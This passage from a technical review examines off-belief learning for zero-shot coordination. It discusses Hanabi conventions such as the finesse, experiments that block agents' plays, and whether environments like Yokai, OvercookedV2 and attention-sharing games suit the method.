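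Card counting makes Bob's move look reckless. Suppose the blue 1 is the only card played so far, and ignore the cards in Alice's hand. Bob's newest card can't be a 3, because the hint didn't mark it, so it could be any of 39 cards. Only 14 of these are playable: two blue 2s and twelve 1s in other colours. The play has about a 36% chance of success.

People made 193 plays of an unmarked card right after a colour hint marked a different card. These plays had a predicted failure rate of 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed, a gap of 63.9 points. Level 5 seldom made such plays, and its gap was 6.1 points. After rank hints, as in Bob's case, the gaps were 45.4 points for people and 1.6 for level 5.

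Fukushima and Puphal attribute this pattern to the finesse, but another convention could produce some of the same plays. *Intro to Referential Sieve* describes a system, also used on hanab.live, in which a colour hint normally means "play the card to the left of the marked one". In its opening example, Bob holds a blue 1 next to a red 3, and Alice names red to tell him to play the blue 1. Both conventions use a hint about one card to refer to another, and Fukushima and Puphal's categories don't separate them.

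### Can a fixed base policy produce a finesse?

Fukushima and Puphal suggest, as "one interpretation", that OBL can't express such hints because its beliefs come from a fixed base policy. If the base policy never uses finesses, the hint contains no message about the newest card.

Level-1 habits may even discourage the finesse. A level-1 Alice who sees that Bob's newest card is playable usually hints at it directly. If she hints at another card instead, a level-2 Bob has reason to think that his newest card is probably not playable. He does not play it, so a level-2 Alice has no reason to try a finesse.

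Learning methods generally miss moves of this kind because both players have to change their behaviour at once, as Hu, Sokota and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Explaining Deviations for Coordination*. If only Alice changes, she wastes a token on a message that Bob ignores, and if only Bob changes, he plays cards that she never meant him to play.

In one illustrative game, Alice stands on a balcony and Bob stands next to a lever. The lever releases either a trampoline or a tiger, and only Alice can see which. Bob sees whether she jumps before he decides whether to pull the lever. Alice survives a jump only if Bob pulls the lever and it releases the trampoline. If it releases the tiger, the tiger eats Bob.

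If Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. But if Alice did jump and Bob trusted her judgement, he would conclude that there must be a trampoline. One standard learning algorithm found the solution that relies on this inference in two of 20 runs, and another found it in none of 24.

Hu and colleagues' planning method, IMPROVISED, starts from a fixed policy that both players know. It searches for a move that the policy would almost never make and a reply that would make the move worthwhile. Both players do this calculation separately, so the player who replies can work out which reply the other expects.

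They tested it in three-player Hanabi, where a finesse uses a different player for each step. In the example from H-Group's *The Finesse*, Alice names red to mark Cathy's red 4, Bob realises that he must have the red 3 and plays his newest unmarked card, and Cathy then plays the red 4. The fixed policy was a clone of human players. The table shows how many finesses each method made in 200 situations that suited one:

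| Method | Finesses |
| --- | --- |
| IMPROVISED, maximising the chance of an improvement | 62 |
| IMPROVISED, maximising the expected score | 51 |
| Search that changes one player's move at a time | 15 |
| The clone without search | 0 |

A fixed starting policy therefore doesn't prevent finesses if the players can search for changes that involve both of them. OBL has no way to account for good reasons Alice could have for a move that the base policy wouldn't make. It uses Bayes' rule only to infer how the base policy could have produced the move, perhaps by mistake.

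But the clone had learned part of the convention from human games. When Hu and colleagues forced the first two players to carry out a finesse, the clone completed it as the third player 86% of the time, and OBL level 5 did so 32% of the time. The 200 situations were also ones in which the clone would complete the finesse. So this experiment doesn't show that the same search would discover finesses if it started from an OBL agent.

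The claim that OBL can't express a finesse may also be too strong in theory. In the balcony game, the softmax rule makes Bob occasionally pull the lever by mistake. Jumping is then slightly less bad for Alice when there is a trampoline, so she jumps by mistake slightly more often in that case. Higher levels could build on this difference, but it disappears as the temperature approaches zero, and the Hanabi agents in effect train at zero temperature. More levels of the same training are therefore unlikely to be enough to produce a finesse.

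### Blocking conventions

A large gap doesn't show how much a convention helps a team, so Fukushima and Puphal measured this by stopping level-5 agents from making certain plays. Whenever an agent chose one of these plays, the program substituted the agent's next choice. Blocking any common play can disrupt a game, so for comparison they also blocked plays at random, equally often.

The test covered the eight categories of play that contributed most to the gap, excluding very rare ones. The largest made up 12.6% of plays and had a gap of 57 points. Blocking it lowered the average score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. The difference of 0.12 points is too small to distinguish from zero.

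When Fukushima and Puphal blocked every play made right after a colour hint marked the card, the agents often made the same play on their next turn instead. The share of plays on cards marked earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and the gap for those plays rose from 6.4 to 17.5 points. The team lost 2.03 points per game, partly because of the delay.

Forbidding the agents to play any card that only colour hints had marked lowered the score much more, by 5.77 points, and shrank the gap to 3.5. The agents mostly played cards whose colour and rank they knew, as level-1 agents do.

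Blocking all eight categories together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77. The most likely reason is that when only one category is blocked, the others can replace it. Blocking all eight also disrupts more turns, but random blocking at the same rate would account for only about 1.03 of the 1.84 points. The 1.03 estimate is less certain because it extrapolates beyond the blocking rates that Fukushima and Puphal tested.

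The agents weren't retrained under these restrictions, and retrained agents might find other ways to communicate and so lose less. This method also can't measure the value of the finesse, because the agents hardly ever use it.

### What the gaps reveal about depth of reasoning

People have a larger gap than level 5, but this doesn't mean that they reason more than five steps ahead. In an appendix, Fukushima and Puphal test whether people's gaps across situations look like a mixture of the gaps at the five OBL levels. The weights follow a Poisson distribution with a single parameter, τ, as in Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy, but cover only levels 1 to 5.

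The test gave no usable estimate of τ. The best fit was at or very near the highest value allowed, 8, because people's gaps were larger than those at any level in 16 of 20 categories. No mixture of the five levels can match those gaps. Adding a constant 14.3 points in these 16 categories improved the fit far more than changing τ did.

When Fukushima and Puphal used only the other four categories, they got a τ of 4.27. They decided on this analysis after seeing the data, and four categories are too few to support a strong conclusion. In three of the four, the gap at level 2 was already about the same as the human gap, and later levels added little.

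The appendix therefore tests whether extra OBL levels can explain how people differ from the agents, and it finds that they can't. It doesn't measure how many steps of reasoning people take while playing. An OBL agent does its level-by-level reasoning during training, and a person can follow a convention from a guide without working out why it makes sense. The result is compatible with the one to three steps that people usually take in unfamiliar games.

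### Players who learned the conventions beforehand

Both human collections come from a site whose players use written conventions. H-Group, which started in 2016, says its members agree on conventions at the beginning of a game. In *The Beginner's Guide*, H-Group asks newcomers to spend about an hour learning the basics, including prompts and finesses.

This may explain why pairs on hanab.live hardly need practice together. Among pairs with only one recorded game together, the gap was still 22.1 points, close to level 5's. These players could have learned the same system even if they had never played together before. Neither study measured the gap for pairs of casual players who had not learned a system, so the human figures are probably higher than a typical pair's.

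An agent trained to copy these games doesn't necessarily learn all of the players' conventions. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 human games and tested it with a level-5 partner. The clone kept the rule that a colour hint marks a playable card, but its gap after a colour hint to a different card was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. The proxies in the 2025 challenge learned from far more games and might do better, but the study didn't test them.

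All the convention gaps come from two-player Hanabi, where a program can calculate the literal risk of every play exactly. In most other tasks, researchers would have to estimate that risk, and errors in the estimate could look like conventions.

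## Deciding whether another environment suits the method

Nearly all the evidence for off-belief learning (OBL) comes from Hanabi, whose rules suit the method unusually well. Players take turns, every game ends, hints must be true, and a program can deal a player any hand. A designer with a different task can check for each of these features before training.

### Do the agents take turns?

OBL leads to a single policy because it fixes what a player assumes about moves already made. When two players move at the same time, neither move is in the past, so that assumption doesn't cover them. Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which Alice and Bob each choose left or right, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

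If they choose simultaneously, there are no past moves for the base policy π0 to explain, and OBL becomes ordinary self-play. Suppose both players go left with probability p. Going left is then worth p and going right is worth 1 − p, so the softmax rule requires

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2p − 1) / T)).

An even split always satisfies this equation. At any temperature T below 0.5, two other values also satisfy it. At T = 0.1, one is above 99.9% and the other below 0.1%. A slight preference for either side makes that side the better choice for both players, so training moves away from the even split and settles on left in some runs and right in others.

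Hu and colleagues' remedy is to put the moves in order without letting the second player see the first move. If Alice moves first, Bob has to assume that she followed π0. The table shows what happens at a temperature close to zero:

| How often π0 goes left | Bob's value for left | Bob's value for right | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Both go left and earn 1 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 | Both go right and earn 1 |
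| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both choose at random and average 0.5 |

Hu and colleagues write that ordering the moves determines which answer the players choose, but this holds only if π0 favours one answer, and then the designers must have agreed on which one. With an even π0, the policy is still unique, as the theorem guarantees, but it earns only half the available reward. Further levels don't help, because level 1 produces another even split for level 2 to start from.

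Trained agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value, so noise in the estimates would break Bob's tie. Alice would then learn his choice, and the team would earn 1 in self-play. Teams from different runs would match only half the time. In a grid of cross-play scores, this failure appears as a mix of perfect scores and zeros.

The order in which the agents move can matter too. Suppose π0 has Alice leaning left and Bob leaning right. If Alice moves first, both go left, and if Bob moves first, both go right. Designers therefore have to agree on the order as well as on π0.

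### Does the game end, and can a program restart it anywhere?

The uniqueness proof assumes a maximum game length, which most designers can impose with a time limit. The guarantee on the score is still weaker in long games with many actions, because the allowance for the softmax rule, t_max × T × ln(number of actions), grows with both.

In the two-player version of Yokai described below, a game has at most 32 steps and roughly 1,000 possible actions. At T = 0.01, the loss could reach 32 × 0.01 × 6.9, or about 2 points, in a game where good teams score 7 or 8. The actual loss is probably smaller, since the rules forbid many of those actions at any step.

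OBL also needs a simulator that can restart from a sampled situation. In Hanabi, the program only has to fill in the player's own hand, but in other tasks it may also have to reconstruct what a partner saw while out of view. A designer can measure how often the samples agree with everything the player has observed. If many samples don't, the agent is learning from situations that could never have occurred.

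The method needs more computation the longer a player waits between turns. The simulated continuation takes only two moves in two-player Hanabi, but a turn in Yokai has four steps, so the program must simulate eight steps for two players and 16 for four.

### Can a random partner reveal anything?

To test whether a task allows grounded communication, a designer can imagine a partner who moves at random and ask whether the agent could still learn anything useful from the partner's moves. In Hanabi, the agent could learn from a random hint. In the cat-and-dog game, it could learn something useful if the partner removed the wall, but not if the partner used the lamp.

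If Alice cannot remove the wall, Bob still ignores the lamp and bails out for 0.5, so Alice bails out first for 1. Every training run finds this policy, so the cross-play score equals the self-play score, even though a team that uses the lamp as a code earns 10.

This failure therefore appears as a low score, not as a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. A designer can detect it by training ordinary self-play agents and comparing their self-play score with level-1 OBL's. In two-player Hanabi, the difference is only about 3.5 points out of 25. A much larger difference would suggest that agents can share most of the useful information only through conventions.

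### Yokai, where hints can be false

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) tested OBL in a game that lacks Hanabi's truthful hints. In the smallest version, nine cards lie face down, three in each of three colours. The players must move them so that each colour forms a connected group.

On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one card. She then either turns over a hint card, which shows one or more colours, or places a face-up hint card on one of the nine cards. She may place it on a card of any colour, so a hint can be ambiguous or false. A player can end the game instead of taking a turn.

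Two players share four hint cards, which gives them at most eight turns. If the cards are correctly grouped at the end, the team scores 5 for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed, and 1 for each one placed correctly, minus 1 for each one placed incorrectly. A team that uses all eight turns and places every hint correctly scores 4. If it stops after six turns with three hints placed correctly and one still face down, it scores 5 + 3 = 8. If it stops with the cards wrongly grouped, it scores zero or less.

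Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained 12 runs of each method. They kept showing each agent the colour of any card it had already looked at, to separate coordination from memory.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play games ended early and won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 | 1.6 | 18% |
| High-entropy PPO | 7.5 | 4.1 | 50% |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 63% |
| OBL level 1 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 43% |
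| OBL level 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 38% |
| OBL level 3 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 41% |
| OBL level 4 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 53% |
| OBL level 5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 47% |

In Hanabi, OBL and high-entropy PPO both beat other-play in cross-play, but here other-play scores highest. Its lead over high-entropy PPO is smaller than the combined standard error, but its two-point lead over the best OBL level is far too large to be due to chance. Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, which is higher than any of these methods scored.

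Ruhdorfer and colleagues attribute OBL's difficulties in the game to hints being unreliable evidence, which makes the belief model's task harder, and to the longer simulated continuations, which make training computationally intensive.

The first explanation doesn't account for the results at level 1. If π0 is random, a hint is equally likely to land on a card of any colour, so the correct level-1 belief ignores hints, and players have to rely on the cards they have looked at themselves. In four turns, a player can look at eight of the nine cards and deduce the ninth, but by then the game is almost over. This fits the average level-1 game length of 28 out of a possible 32 steps.

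Ignoring hints explains a low self-play score, but it doesn't explain why the cross-play score is another 1.7 points lower. In Hanabi, the gap between the two scores at level 1 was only 0.07. In theory, there is only one level-1 policy, so the Yokai runs must have learned different approximations of it, even though Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that their policies and belief models converged.

Ties between equally good arrangements are a plausible cause. The team can gather the blue cards on the left or on the right, and small training errors could decide which side an agent prefers. The other-play results support this: shuffling only the colours during training gave a cross-play score of 2.1, while rotating only the board gave 4.8, as high as doing both. Most of the incompatible habits in those runs therefore seem to have involved positions. Adding rotations to OBL training would test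 whether this is also true of OBL agents.

Higher levels also gained less than they do in Hanabi. The scoring gives a level-1 player a reason to place correct hints, so a level-2 player should be able to start trusting them. But the cross-play score did not rise at level 2, whereas in Hanabi it rose by more than two points.

A designer could instead start from a base policy that places hints truthfully. If a hint card shows blue and green, a player who knows nothing else about the marked card would then give each of those colours a 50% chance. The policy would still be unique, but designers would have to agree in advance that hints are true.

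More randomness doesn't solve Yokai either. Forkel and colleagues could close the gap there only with an entropy bonus so strong that agents couldn't learn the game. Always taking the most probable action after training recovers much of the score lost to randomness in Hanabi and Overcooked, but it did not in Yokai.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues found an extreme case with three players, where their high-entropy agents learned to end the game on the first move and won by luck about 3% to 4% of the time. The agents averaged 0.9 points in both self-play and cross-play, so the gap between the two disappeared even though the agents weren't coordinating.

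However, independently developed agents can coordinate in this game. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports a cross-play score of 7.3 for programs written by GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 for those by Claude Fable 5.1, under the same rules and with the same memory aid. Without the aid, the programs scored 6.5 and 6.9, both above the human average. In the full 16-card game, where PPO failed to learn even in self-play, both models' programs scored 8.0.

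### Is the problem really coordination?

Agents may score poorly in cross-play because they fail in unfamiliar situations rather than because their conventions are incompatible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that such failures were the main problem in the original Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen.

They trained ten teams separately, but periodically paired agents from different teams and saved some of the situations they reached. Each team then started its practice games from these situations, without training with another team. In a kitchen called Forced Coordination, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, and the gap with self-play shrank from 61 to 8. In Counter Circuit, cross-play rose from 59 to 140. Forkel and colleagues also raised cross-play scores in Overcooked with a strong entropy bonus.

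One variant of the cat-and-dog game can be solved without OBL's special beliefs. Alice presses one of several buttons, each of which lights an odd-numbered or even-numbered bulb depending on the pet, so Bob can always identify the pet if he knows this rule. Self-play agents failed with new partners because they had practised with only a few of the buttons. A best response to a random Alice, which is level 1 of a k-level hierarchy, scored perfectly with every partner.

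Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make coordination itself matter. In its main test kitchens, only one cook can see the recipe, and the other has to find out what to cook. The kitchens differ in how that can happen:

- In the grounded kitchens, the informed cook can press a button that shows her partner the recipe, at a cost.
- In the test-time kitchens, there is no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct.
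- In the demonstration kitchens, the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the informed cook uses.

The table compares the best cross-play score among Gessler and colleagues' four methods with the best score for programs written by language models. The four methods were self-play, self-play from varied starting situations, other-play, and training with a population of self-play agents.

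| Kitchen | Best of the four training methods | Best written programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 218 |
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 197 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 211 |

Gessler and colleagues did not run OBL, but they expected it to do well in the grounded kitchens, where pressing the button is like removing the wall in the cat-and-dog game, and to do poorly in the test-time kitchens. The prediction is reasonable but untested. Both cooks act on every step, so to test it a designer would first have to make them take turns, which would double the number of steps.

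GPT-6 Astra's programs beat all four training methods in every kitchen, which is good evidence that the kitchens are solvable. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the scores, because the model could not name any of the six layouts when asked.

### When the rules give players nothing to agree on

In some tasks, agents have several equally good choices and the rules give no reason to prefer one. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a game in which two players must pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to prepare before each makes a private choice. The cards' colours and positions carry no meaning, and strangers who choose at random match 20% of the time.

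Self-play agents learned a rule such as "always pick the red card" and matched every time with their own partners, but only at the chance rate with others. Other-play prevents that rule but gives agents no other way to coordinate, so they matched only at the chance rate even with their own partners. High-entropy PPO also failed to beat chance in cross-play.

Benintendi and colleagues' method, called MATE, lets people's habit of following each other's gaze inspire a signal for agents. Each agent receives a map of which parts of the scene its partner's network gave most weight to on the previous step. Training combines other-play with a term that draws the agent's attention towards the objects its partner is about to focus on:

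attention loss = −Σ q(e) ln p(e).

Here p(e) is the share of the agent's attention on object e, and q(e) gives more weight to objects that the partner will focus on sooner. With the card game's setting of 0.9, an object the partner will focus on in three steps counts 0.9³, or about 73%, as much as one the partner is focusing on now.

MATE agents gradually focused on the same card. They matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs. Agents trained with the other methods couldn't see a partner's attention, so part of MATE's advantage comes from an extra communication channel. But the channel wasn't enough by itself, since cross-play fell back to chance when the researchers removed either other-play or the attention loss.

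They did not test OBL, but the off-belief operator suggests that it would also stay at chance. A random partner's choice of card gives Bob no reason to prefer any of the five. Even if the players could see each other pointing at cards during the preparation steps, a level-1 agent would treat the pointing as random, and a level-2 agent would have no pattern to build on.

MATE also did best in a foraging game and in the simple demonstration kitchen, where it averaged 132 in cross-play, compared with 117 for other-play. The benefit was smaller in the kitchen, partly because the cooks' fields of view overlapped on only about 262 of 400 steps. Other-play had scored 47 in Gessler and colleagues' experiment. Benintendi and colleagues attribute its improvement to centring each agent's view on itself, which made it harder for agents to form habits tied to fixed places in the kitchen.

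MATE needs a program that can identify the important objects during training. It also requires partners to share their attention maps, which a human could not do directly, and so far all its partners have been AI agents.

### Mazes, robots, language and opponents

Ruhdorfer and colleagues believe that they were the first to implement OBL outside Hanabi. Apart from the cat-and-dog game, at least one earlier example used OBL as part of a larger method. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a maze with two players in separate rooms. One knows which of two exits the other should take, but they can communicate only from working phone booths.

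Training has two stages. In the first, the players earn a bonus for reaching places where one player's actions can change what the other observes. OBL is meant to stop them from giving the messages any meaning while they look for the booths. In the second, ordinary Q-learning replaces OBL so that they can develop a code. The researchers expected the first stage to help with unfamiliar partners but did not explore this, so the maze is an example of a different use for OBL, not evidence that it helps with zero-shot coordination.

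There seem to be no published applications of OBL to robots or continuous control. Such tasks fail several of the tests above. Robots usually move at the same time, a program can't reset the physical world to a sampled state, and random movements seldom accomplish anything. A simulator can be reset, but the other two problems remain. Driving adds another problem. Nothing forces a car to turn in the direction it signals, so an agent with a random base policy would treat the indicator light as meaningless.

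Language has the same difficulty if speakers can say anything. A base policy that picks a random true statement would restore grounded meanings. In the earlier example with a red 1, a red 2 and a blue 1, two of the permitted words are true of each card. A listener who hears "red" from such a speaker would therefore give each red card a 50% chance of being the one meant, as the literal listener does in the Rational Speech Acts model. The designers would still need to agree on what the words mean, as people who share a language already do.

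OBL also assumes that all players share one reward. In poker, an agent that treated an opponent's past bets as random would miss that a large bet often means a strong hand. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the method to games where players' interests partly or fully conflict. They propose averaging beliefs across levels and sampling the other player's next move from lower levels, which might lead to a Nash equilibrium. No such extension seems to have been published.

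### Conventions that form during play

People who meet as strangers often develop conventions as they interact. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that OBL doesn't capture this and call for fundamentally new methods.

Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds of the cat-and-dog game and see the pet after each round. In the first round, Alice turns the lamp on for a cat. Bob doesn't know what this means and bails out for 0.5, but then he sees the cat. If Alice keeps using the lamp the same way and Bob assumes she will, they earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. OBL agents that start from a random base policy remove the wall every time and earn 50.

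OvercookedV2's test-time kitchens require cooks to learn what a signal means, which they can work out from successful deliveries. The programs in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* can do this kind of learning. Some signal a convention, check whether the partner is following it, and start a new one if not.

The off-belief operator doesn't strictly rule this out. The designers could choose a base policy that uses the lamp at random in the first round and nearly always repeats the same code afterwards. Bob would then learn the code from the first round, and Alice, expecting this, would have a reason to establish a code in that round. By this calculation, agents from separate runs would also earn about 90.5, whichever way Alice first used the lamp.

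But the designers would have to agree that Alice keeps the same code from one round to the next. If her designer had taught her to reverse it every round, a Bob who expects her to keep it would name the wrong pet in the second round. Treutlein and colleagues' two-round lever game has the same problem, because a team that always repeats does as well as a team that always switches, but a player from one fails when paired with a player from the other.
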